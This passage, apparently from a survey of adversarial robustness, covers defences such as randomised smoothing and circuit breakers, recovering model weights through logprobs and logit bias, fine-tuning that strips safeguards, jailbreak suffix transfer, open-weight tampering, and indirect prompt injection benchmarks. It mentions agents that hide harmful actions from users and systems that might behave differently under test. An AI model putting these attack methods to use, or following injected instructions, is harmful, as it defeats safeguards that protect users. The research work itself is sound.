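Even so, attackers may have the advantage. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that attacks scaled faster than adversarial training on every model it studied. It adds that larger adversarially trained models might favour defenders in the long run.

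### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, a form of robust inference, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The noise η adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to each pixel value. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the most common label of f(x + η), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f labels a share p of the noisy copies A, where p is more than half. An attacker then adds a change δ with L2 size r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The following steps show how far the share of A can fall:

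1. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the B labels on the far side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, proves that no other f with the same p loses more of its A labels.
2. Let t be the distance from x to this boundary. Along any one direction, the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so p = Φ(t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Therefore t = σΦ⁻¹(p).
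3. After the attack, the centre of the cloud is only t − r from the boundary, and the share of A is Φ((t − r)/σ).
4. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than t.

The label therefore can't change within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The formula also holds with more than two classes, because the other labels' probabilities sum to at most 1 − p.

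The guarantee is the same in the white-box, gray-box and black-box settings, because it holds even if the attacker has the weights, knows σ and can use any algorithm. Better attacks can't reduce R, but they have repeatedly reduced the measured robustness of other defences.

The attacker's knowledge can matter when a real system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. An attacker who could predict the noise might find an image for which that sample is misleading, so the defender needs fresh random numbers for each input.

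Estimating p also takes a lot of computation. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91, so using a hundred times as much computation for each answer increases the largest provable radius by only about 55%.

More noise doesn't always help, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. Doubling σ to 1 raises the radius above 0.64 only if p stays above 0.74.

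The guarantee covers only small changes. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it covers up to 0.4/255, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The guarantee also means only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

### Defences that adapt at test time

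Adaptive test-time defences run an optimisation on each input before making a prediction. Some adjust the input, for example with small steps that raise the network's confidence in its initial prediction, while others adjust some of the network's weights or activations. Ten steps that adjust the input would take about 20 units on the scale used above, compared with 1 for an ordinary prediction.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues compared networks using a range of these methods with the same networks without the run-time optimisation. Under careful attack, none of the methods significantly improved robustness, and some reduced it.

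Such a gain can vanish under extra attacks. The RobustBench entry by Kang et al. mentioned earlier includes a block that solves a differential equation for each input. Its score fell to 64.20% under extra attacks, the same score as that of an adversarially trained network by Rebuffi et al. without such a block.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers show that robust training can be hard to tell from robust inference. They are designed to interrupt a language model while it is writing a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues, who designed them, argue that different jailbreaks lead the model through similar internal states, so defenders can target those states without anticipating every prompt.

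The method uses harmful texts xₛ and ordinary conversations xᵣ. It compares the activations h of the model being changed with the activations h₀ of a frozen copy of the original:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀(xₛ), h(xₛ)))

retain loss = ‖h₀(xᵣ) − h(xᵣ)‖₂

The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones, which disrupts the harmful answer. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the originals. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both.

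The survey *Safety at Scale* lists circuit breakers under robust inference and wrongly says they work "without retraining". In the original paper, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed. The mistake may come from the paper's introduction, which claims that the approach "sidesteps the need for additional training". The survey also defines robust inference as changing a model's "internal mechanisms or training", which hardly separates it from robust training.

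Over ten tests, one of them without an attack, circuit breakers reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Some of the attacks used gradients or changed the model's activations directly. Nasr and colleagues later tested twelve defences, including circuit breakers, with adaptive attacks, and most of the defences failed badly. Circuit breakers offer no protection against an ordinary adversarial example, because a wrong label such as "cat" isn't harmful in itself.

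The same paper includes a run-time version. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's activations as the model writes each token, and the system replaces the answer with a refusal if the probe flags any token. With the same training data, the better of two probes reduced Mistral's average over five tests to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. This comparison favours the probe, because the attacker in these tests didn't know about it. Both defences target the same internal states, but circuit breakers change the model's weights, while the probe only monitors the model.

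### Other defences on the border

Randomised smoothing also falls between robust training and robust inference. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of about 28, or 43 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. An ordinary classifier would often fail on such images, so developers usually train the network on noisy images first. They can instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, which makes the method look like purification. *Safety at Scale* lists FViT, a vision transformer that uses this kind of denoised smoothing, under robust architecture.

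Wu and colleagues classify defences that give random answers as inference-stage defences, but a defender who trains a network for smoothing also acts at the training stage.

In "Divided We Fall", Meymani and Razavi-Far combine nine networks. They first train one on ordinary images, four on FGSM examples and four on PGD examples, then train them all together. At run time, a gate sets how much weight each network's answer gets for each input. The robustness comes from both the training and the gate. The computation needed for each answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

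MixedNUTS, another entry on RobustBench, combines the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate but less robust one, with no additional training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 83.08% without an attack and 41.80% under attack. Compared with the leader in the earlier table, it is nearly eight points more accurate without an attack and less than one point less accurate under attack. The mixing happens at run time, but the robustness comes mainly from an existing adversarially trained network.

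### Three meanings of "stage"

The stage of a defence can mean when the defender does the work it requires, what the defender changes, or when the defence acts on an attack. A defence's stage often depends on which meaning is used, as the next table shows.

| Defence | When the defender pays | What the defender changes | When the defence acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | During training | The weights | As the model computes its answer |
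| Randomised smoothing | Usually during training, then for every answer | The computation, and usually the weights | As the model computes its answer |
| Adaptive test-time defence | For every answer | The input, activations or weights | Before or during the computation |
| Circuit breakers | During fine-tuning | The weights, through adapters | While the model writes |
| Probe | While training the probe, then a little for every answer | Nothing in the model | While the model writes |
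| Purification | While training the purifier, then for every answer | The input | Before the model reads the input |

Training a defence into the weights takes computing time once, while a run-time defence uses more with every answer. If a run-time defence adds a tenth of a second of GPU time to each answer, then after 12,000 answers it has used as much as the 20 minutes of training for circuit breakers. *Saffron-1* (2025) argues that research on language model safety has focused mainly on training, and proposes using more computing power at run time instead.

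Who can use a defence depends on what it changes. Someone building a product on a closed model may be able to purify its inputs, but can't add circuit breakers without access to the weights.

The third question hardly separates robust training from robust inference, because adversarial examples and jailbreaks are both used at run time. Adversarial training changes the weights earlier, but those weights resist an attack only when the network processes the altered image, so adversarial training would count as robust inference by this criterion.

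*Safety at Scale* uses two of these meanings when it sorts jailbreak defences by stage. It sorts input and output defences by when they act, and defences against harmful fine-tuning by when the defender changes the model (during alignment, during fine-tuning or after fine-tuning). The input defences include both SmoothLLM, which alters each prompt at run time, and PEARL, which trains the model on the worst orderings of the examples in a prompt.

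## Degrees of access to large models between open weights and a chat window

Someone who downloads an open-weight language model can compute its gradients, retrain it and run it without any filter, while someone with a chat window can only type messages and read the answers. Many attackers have a level of access between these two, because companies sell other kinds of access and publish parts of their closed models or models related to them.

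| Access | Example | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A chat window | Repeated attempts, judged by the answers |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns the probability of each token it writes | A measure of progress before an attack succeeds |
| Control over output scores | A "logit bias" setting, which raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens | The power to force or ban tokens, and to bring hidden scores into view |
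| Fine-tuning service | A company trains a private copy of its model on the customer's examples | Changes to the weights, and sometimes a report of the training loss |
| Known public component | A public image encoder inside a closed model | Exact gradients through part of the system |
| Open-weight relative | An open model trained on the closed model's answers | Approximate gradients through the whole system |
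| Full weights | A downloaded model | Exact gradients, any change to the weights, and a choice of which defences to run |

An attacker with full weights can reproduce the first five kinds of access on a private copy. The kinds in the middle have no natural order, because a fine-tuning customer who can't see token probabilities and an attacker who sees them but can't fine-tune each have something the other lacks.

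Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose a model starts its answer with a particular word 1% of the time. An API that returns probabilities can show this in one query. An attacker who sees only text would need about 9,900 answers to estimate the figure to within a tenth of its value, and so could easily miss a prompt change that raised it from 1% to 1.1%.

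### What providers offered in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict access to token probabilities on their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't request these probabilities or set the temperature (the randomness of token choice) when a model reasons before it answers. Customers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they never return probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API ignores requests for token probabilities or a logit bias.

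Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Later, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why newer models did not return these probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the omission was intentional and applied to all Gemini 3 models.

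Providers' policies on fine-tuning have diverged. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Since July, existing customers have been able to fine-tune only if they have used a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 none of them will be able to start new jobs. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, alongside Amazon's models and Meta's Llama.

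None of these notices explains the restrictions, so it's unclear whether security had anything to do with them. With these restrictions, what an API reveals depends on the model, the settings and the date, so "API access" now describes an attacker little better than "black-box" does.

### From output scores to weights

An attacker can sometimes use one kind of access to gain another. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used token probabilities and a logit bias to recover some of the weights of closed models.

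Their attack relies on the shape of a language model's last layer. Just before this layer, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The number h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

where z is the list of logits and g(p) is the hidden state for prompt p. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Since every list of logits is a mixture of the h columns of W, the lists can vary in at most h independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends.

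#### A model with width 2

In this example, an attacker sends three prompts to a model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. The attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Weights in the last layer | Prompt 1, hidden state (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden state (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 5 | 7 | −4 |
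| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| D | (1, −3) | −1 | −5 | 8 |
| E | (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | −8 |

Token A's logit for prompt 1, for example, is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The third column of logits equals twice the first minus twice the second, so it adds no information. For token A, this gives 2 × 5 − 2 × 7 = −4.

With thousands of prompts, the attacker looks for such dependence by computing singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. For these three columns the values are 18, 6 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden width is 2, and more prompts would add only zeros. With only the first two prompts, the attacker would also find two values above zero but couldn't tell whether a third prompt would add another. The attack therefore needs more prompts than the model's width.

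In practice, rounding errors turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring values. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models. For five of them, the estimated width was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 and showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation recovers W, but only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. If the first weight of every token doubles and the first number in every hidden state halves, all the logits stay the same, so an attacker cannot use them to tell the two versions apart.

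Knowledge of a public component can remove this ambiguity. If the attacker has the part of the model that computes the hidden states, the first two prompts give two equations for token A's weights (a, b):

2a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 7

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 3. Zanella-Béguelin et al. used a similar method in 2021 to extract a private last layer from a model with a public encoder.

#### From an API to the logits

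No commercial API known to Carlini and colleagues returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A large bias brings an unlikely token into the top five. The reported log probabilities differ from the logits by the same unknown amount for every token, which cancels out when the attacker subtracts one from another:

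z_D − z_A = y_D − y_A − b

where y is a log probability and b is the bias added to token D. In the toy model's first prompt, a bias of 10 gives D a log probability of about −0.03 and A one of about −4.03. The difference is 4, and subtracting the bias leaves −6, which is the true gap between D's logit of −1 and A's of 5.

Each query reveals four logits in this way. To find the width of babbage, an older OpenAI model, an attacker needs a little over 2,048 logits for each of a little over 2,048 prompts, or roughly a million queries. The paper gives an upper limit of 4 million. Its reported costs were low:

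| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed all five widths, but asked for the last two to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the three newest models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data from the attack.

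An attacker who starts with black-box access therefore ends up with some of the target's weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for these weights, and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. But the width is often a clue to the size of the whole model, which OpenAI had kept secret. Finlayson et al. independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

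#### How the providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding token probabilities alone would not have stopped it, because an attacker who can still set a logit bias can adjust it until a different token becomes the most likely, which reveals the difference between the two tokens' logits. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack that used both logit bias and probabilities. A provider could therefore raise the attack's cost, though not prevent it, by allowing each feature on its own but not both together. It could also remove the logit bias or replace it with a list of banned tokens.

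OpenAI's API documentation page *Create chat completion* still describes both features, though support varies by model. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits, but some newer models now restrict temperature too. GPT-6 models don't accept a temperature setting while reasoning, and Anthropic accepts only the default for Claude 4.7 and later models.

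Information can also leak to someone who has neither an account with the provider nor a chat window. When OpenAI streams an answer in encrypted pieces, an eavesdropper could infer something about the text from the size of each piece. OpenAI therefore adds random characters by default to make the sizes more uniform. The table of access types does not include this kind of attacker.

### Changing weights without seeing them

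An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service chooses the training data D and receives the use of a model with weights

θ′ = Train(θ, D)

but never sees these or the original weights θ. As noted earlier, a scale of knowledge can't express this ability. Compare someone who attacks a service built on a public model, and who knows every weight but can't alter the copy that the service runs. One attacker can read the weights and the other can change them, and neither has the other's ability.

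The changed model is normally a private copy, so other customers' models are unaffected. The danger is that the attacker can use this copy for things the original would have refused.

Qi et al.'s 2023 attack, mentioned earlier, used ten harmful examples. The review in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes another attack, which removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. It also describes how fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can remove part of a model's safety training. This is difficult for a provider to prevent by screening uploads, because the training set may contain nothing to reject.

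*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune at the time. Its method trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, and it removed the safeguards entirely despite the providers' moderation systems. In several cases, newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. Jailbreaks that work well as ordinary prompts also tend to work well in fine-tuning data, so the two vulnerabilities may have a common cause. Even so, a provider that stopped every jailbreak prompt might still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

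Adding more stages of defence doesn't necessarily help. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API that defeated four layers of defence:

- screening of the uploaded data;
- safety examples mixed into the training data;
- a test of the finished model;
- a filter on the model's answers.

These layers cover training and inference, so sorting them by stage would have made the system look well protected.

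The fine-tuning service can also leak information about the original model. Many services report the training loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the customer's chosen answer. The survey describes Fun-tuning, an attack that uses these losses to guide its search for prompt injections that work on closed models. A provider that hides token probabilities but reports the training loss may therefore reveal much of the same information. Google has withdrawn probabilities for Gemini 3 models and opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning, so the amount of detail in its loss reports matters.

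### Public components and open-weight relatives

An attacker who can't get gradients from a closed model can sometimes get them from a public component of it or from a related open-weight model. A public component, such as the image encoder in the attacks discussed earlier, gives exact gradients, but only for that component. With a related open-weight model, the attacker can compute gradients all the way from the prompt to the answer, but they are a different model's gradients.

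The best-known attack through related models is GCG, a gradient-based jailbreak method that Zou et al. introduced in 2023. It searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added to a harmful request, that makes a model more likely to begin complying. The attacker uses gradients to narrow down the possible token substitutions, then tests the most promising ones. Zou et al. optimised each suffix over many requests and several open-weight models at once. Some suffixes then worked on closed models, far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2.

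The surrogates included Vicuna, whose developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna was therefore related to GPT-3.5 through its training data, even though the two models shared no weights. This may explain some of the difference between the targets.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger search. It optimised a single suffix on Vicuna-7B, using 25 requests and 500 steps, then tested it on closed models with a larger set of requests. The suffix succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were low, but higher than GCG's. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result has little practical importance now, because OpenAI set October 2026 as the model's shutdown date.

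*Snare* (2026) tested adversarial suffixes from three open-weight models on open and closed targets, and those built on LLaMA-3-8B transferred best to other designs. Suffixes transferred much less well between a base model and a version of it fine-tuned with small adapters. A company's fine-tuned version of a public model may therefore be harder to attack through the original than their shared origin suggests.

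Researchers can't yet predict transfer reliably. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) optimised 10,000 suffixes for each model it studied and found that similarity in meaning between two prompts only weakly predicts whether a suffix will carry over from one to the other. An attacker who can query the target can try many suffixes instead of predicting which will transfer.

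None of the closed models tested in *TAO-Attack* and *Snare* was still among the most capable by late 2026. On this evidence, transferring a single fixed suffix has become a weak attack on closed models. An attacker can still use a related model as the starting point for a search that also queries the target.

### What open weights allow

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware decides which defences to run. Input filters, purifiers, output classifiers and probes are separate software, and an attacker can leave them out. The provider can't limit queries, close accounts or recall the model after discovering a weakness. The stage of a defence is a good guide to whether an attacker will face it, because only defences in the weights or the training data reach the attacker along with the model.

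The attacker can also try to remove these remaining defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this tampering, a term that covers fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights), direct edits to the weights and steering (adjusting the activations while the model runs). It points out that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering tests. A report that covers only jailbreak prompts therefore assumes an attacker with fewer capabilities than anyone who downloads the model.

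*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for measuring what a model can do once its safeguards are gone. It includes a training set of 51 harmful requests with compliant answers for deliberately removing the safeguards, and 20 more requests for testing. It also adjusts the fine-tuning settings automatically, because small differences in these settings have been enough to break safeguards meant to resist tampering.

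Some developers of tamper-resistant models train the model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins it, leaving the attacker with nothing useful. A test of such a defence has to measure both how often the tampered model complies with harmful requests and how capable it still is, since a ruined model may comply without being able to help. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat defences against fine-tuning.

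*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the data before training. Safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and an attacker can reverse that. If the model never learned the material, the attacker must find it and teach it to the model. Filtering suits specialised facts better than general skills such as programming, which a developer can't filter out without making the model less useful. It also offers little protection if the attacker can paste the missing material into the prompt.

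It is hard to say which approach works best, because researchers have tested them with different attacks, threat models and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) made results comparable by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including ordinary and specially defended versions. But a fixed set of attacks can miss an attack designed for a particular defence, as Nasr and colleagues showed in their tests of language model defences.

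*TamperBench* estimates that the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. Capabilities that closed providers now guard with filters and account checks may therefore soon be available in open-weight models without those safeguards.

### The same labels for auditors

Auditors, who test models for safety, also have different degrees of access, which researchers describe with the same colour labels. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors should be able to do more than send prompts and read answers. With white-box access, auditors can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internals and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its training data and internal test results.

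Defenders plan for attackers with white-box access as a worst case, whereas a developer can grant or refuse that access to an auditor. White-box access includes black-box access, so an auditor who has the weights can run every black-box test on the same model, but a failed black-box attack shows little about what someone with the weights could do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It stresses that auditors can use the same tests on any type of model, and that developers can give this access with less risk to their secrets. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if auditors query the same system that customers use, with the same filters and settings, and if the system doesn't behave differently under test.

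The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the least an auditor needs and the other what a rigorous audit requires. How much access is enough depends on which attackers the audit is meant to cover. If customers can fine-tune a model, its auditors should be able to fine-tune it too, which a developer can arrange without showing them the weights. If a model's weights are open, auditors should test attacks that tamper with them.

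Restrictions on attackers can also limit outside auditors. *Jailbreak-Tuning* depended on fine-tuning access to closed models. After May 2026, a research group that had never used OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning would have needed a separate agreement with the company to start such a study on its models.

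## Systems built around large models: input channels and layered defences

An assistant that reads email or browses the web takes in text from people who have no account with its provider and may not know which model it uses. The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box describe attackers in this position poorly, because their chances of success depend mainly on which content they can write or edit and what the assistant has permission to do.

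### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4. They describe several ways to deliver the attacker's instructions:

- putting them on a web page, in a social media post or in a public code repository that the system is likely to retrieve;
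- emailing them to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail;
- tricking users into pasting them into a chat themselves;
- hiding them in an image, or planting a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

Bing Chat's sidebar, for example, followed text on an open web page that the user could not see.

The damage depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can only summarise pages, an attacker can make it mislead its user or recommend a scam site. If it can also read and send email, the same kind of text can leak private messages or spread to other people's assistants like a computer worm. Greshake and colleagues point out that these attacks require less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The six assets listed earlier for an attack on a classifier include neither write access to a channel nor the target's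 permissions.

### AgentDojo and what the attacker needs to know

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark for such attacks on agents. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. One user task is to count the day's appointments, and one attacker goal is to have a security code emailed to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

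40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

The attack text goes into emails, files or web pages that the agent will open. After the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated environment to determine, for example, whether the agent sent the code. A language model would be an unreliable judge because the injected instructions might mislead it too.

Against GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, a generic attack message succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Addressing both the model and the user by their correct names raised this only to 47.7%, while a wrong name for either lowered it to about 23%. An attacker who knows neither name therefore loses little by leaving both out. The environment and the goal made far more difference. Attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. One goal in the travel agency required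 two unrelated actions, and no attack achieved it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how much access to the weights helps an attacker, using 80 AgentDojo pairs. The white-box attack was GCG, adapted to prompt injection. In the black-box attack, TAP, one language model writes injections, another scores the target's responses, and the search continues from the most promising attempts. The target in this table is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A reusable injection has to work on many user tasks instead of one that the attacker knows in advance.

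| Attack | Access to the target | Success, known task | Success, reusable injection | Time per run, known task | Time per run, reusable injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 23.0% | 24.1% | 1.5 hours | 21.9 hours |
| TAP | Outputs only | 44.6% | 45.2% | 0.6 hours | 2.4 hours |

GCG did at least as well in the two environments tested when it chose substitutions at random instead of by gradient, so the gradients gave it little or no help. By the nesting argument, an attacker with the weights could also run TAP, so having the weights is no handicap. The table therefore shows that this gradient attack is weak at this task.

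Hofer and colleagues treat knowledge of the user's task as a separate axis from knowledge of the model, and task knowledge mattered against GPT-5, a stronger target. Reusable injections succeeded against it 4.7% of the time overall, but never in the travel agency setting, which was not used in the search for those injections.

The result also depends on where the text enters the agent. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical attack text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Among the 13 models tested, 35 of the 78 pairs ranked differently in the two channels, so testing only one channel often gives the wrong answer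 about which model is safer. For most models, though, testing descriptions as well as outputs revealed no large hidden weakness, and the worst measured rate rose by a median of only 1.4 percentage points.

### Attackers inside or near the system

Robots also face attackers whose advantage doesn't come from knowledge of the model. A survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, keeps the white-box, gray-box and black-box labels and adds a system-level adversary, who can reach the robot's internal messages, network, credentials or cloud services. This attacker could forge a movement command without knowing the model's weights. The survey also treats physical proximity as a separate dimension. Someone who can hold a printed sign in front of a robot may be able to give it instructions. This attack can succeed even when the camera and text recognition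 work perfectly, because the robot wrongly treats text in its surroundings as a command.

Attackers can also target an agent's long-term memory. An injection in a web page usually stops working when the page leaves the conversation, but one stored in memory can reappear in later tasks. Only 2 of the survey's 58 attack records directly cover memory, retrieved documents and similar context, compared with 29 for cameras and other sensors.

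*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of 85 papers on agents, concludes that black-box access is enough for several high-impact attacks, including prompt injection and the abuse of tools. Persistent backdoors often require more access. Of the 85 papers, 56 study attacks on what the agent reads, and only four study attacks on its tools and the code it runs. Hossain and colleagues attribute this imbalance partly to convenience, since attacking an agent's inputs requires only API access. The literature may therefore make black-box attacks look more dominant than they are.

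### Attempts, skill and money

How often attackers can try, how skilled they are and how much they can spend also predict whether they succeed against large models, but the white-box, gray-box and black-box labels leave out all three.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Overall, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers know, but they did not need any model's weights. The organisers have repeated the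 contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but more attempts do not necessarily break every target. Roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, all within 13 of the 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

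The earlier examples of repeated attempts used a single chance of success per try. If that chance, p, varies between targets and the tries are independent, the share of targets that falls within N tries is

S(N) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

where E is the average over targets. Suppose half of all forbidden requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half 0.1%. The average chance on the first try is about 5%. If every request had that chance, 100 tries would break 99% of them. In fact, 100 tries break nearly all of the easy half and under a tenth of the hard half, or 55% overall.

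This variation between requests can also produce a power law, in which the share of requests that still resist falls as a power of N. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the share that resists N tries is 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. Hughes et al. reported in 2024 that a power law describes Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many random variations of a prompt, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no clean power law. It also argues that the limited size of the datasets explains a reported switch to faster, exponential growth at large N. In any finite set of requests, only the hardest remain after enough tries, and their number then shrinks exponentially. Until researchers settle the question, a success rate measured at 100 tries is a poor basis for predicting the rate at 10,000.

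More effort on a single line of attack also brings diminishing returns. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that most successful iterative attacks succeeded within the first few steps.

Hofer and colleagues measured the effect of an AI attacker's skill by changing the model that writes TAP's injections while keeping the attacker's access and algorithm the same. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, the success rate of reusable injections fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B, and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Part of the difference may come from refusals, since models with safety training sometimes decline to write attacks.

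Human skill is just as uneven, and a few participants in the competition had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, four of which each came from a single person. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an expert who beats the hardest target can reuse the attack against many others.

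Attackers can pay for both attempts and skill. The competition's prize pool was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the participants' time.

### Attacks without a fixed budget

Researchers could compare attacks on image models partly because they all agreed on a value of ε. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models has lost this common measure and is worse off for it. Their 2026 version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

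They trace the problem to what makes an output wrong. The right label for an image depends on the image, whereas instructions for a weapon are forbidden whatever the prompt was. A jailbreak therefore has no natural limit like ε on how much the attacker can change the input. Many threat models also let the attacker fine-tune the model.

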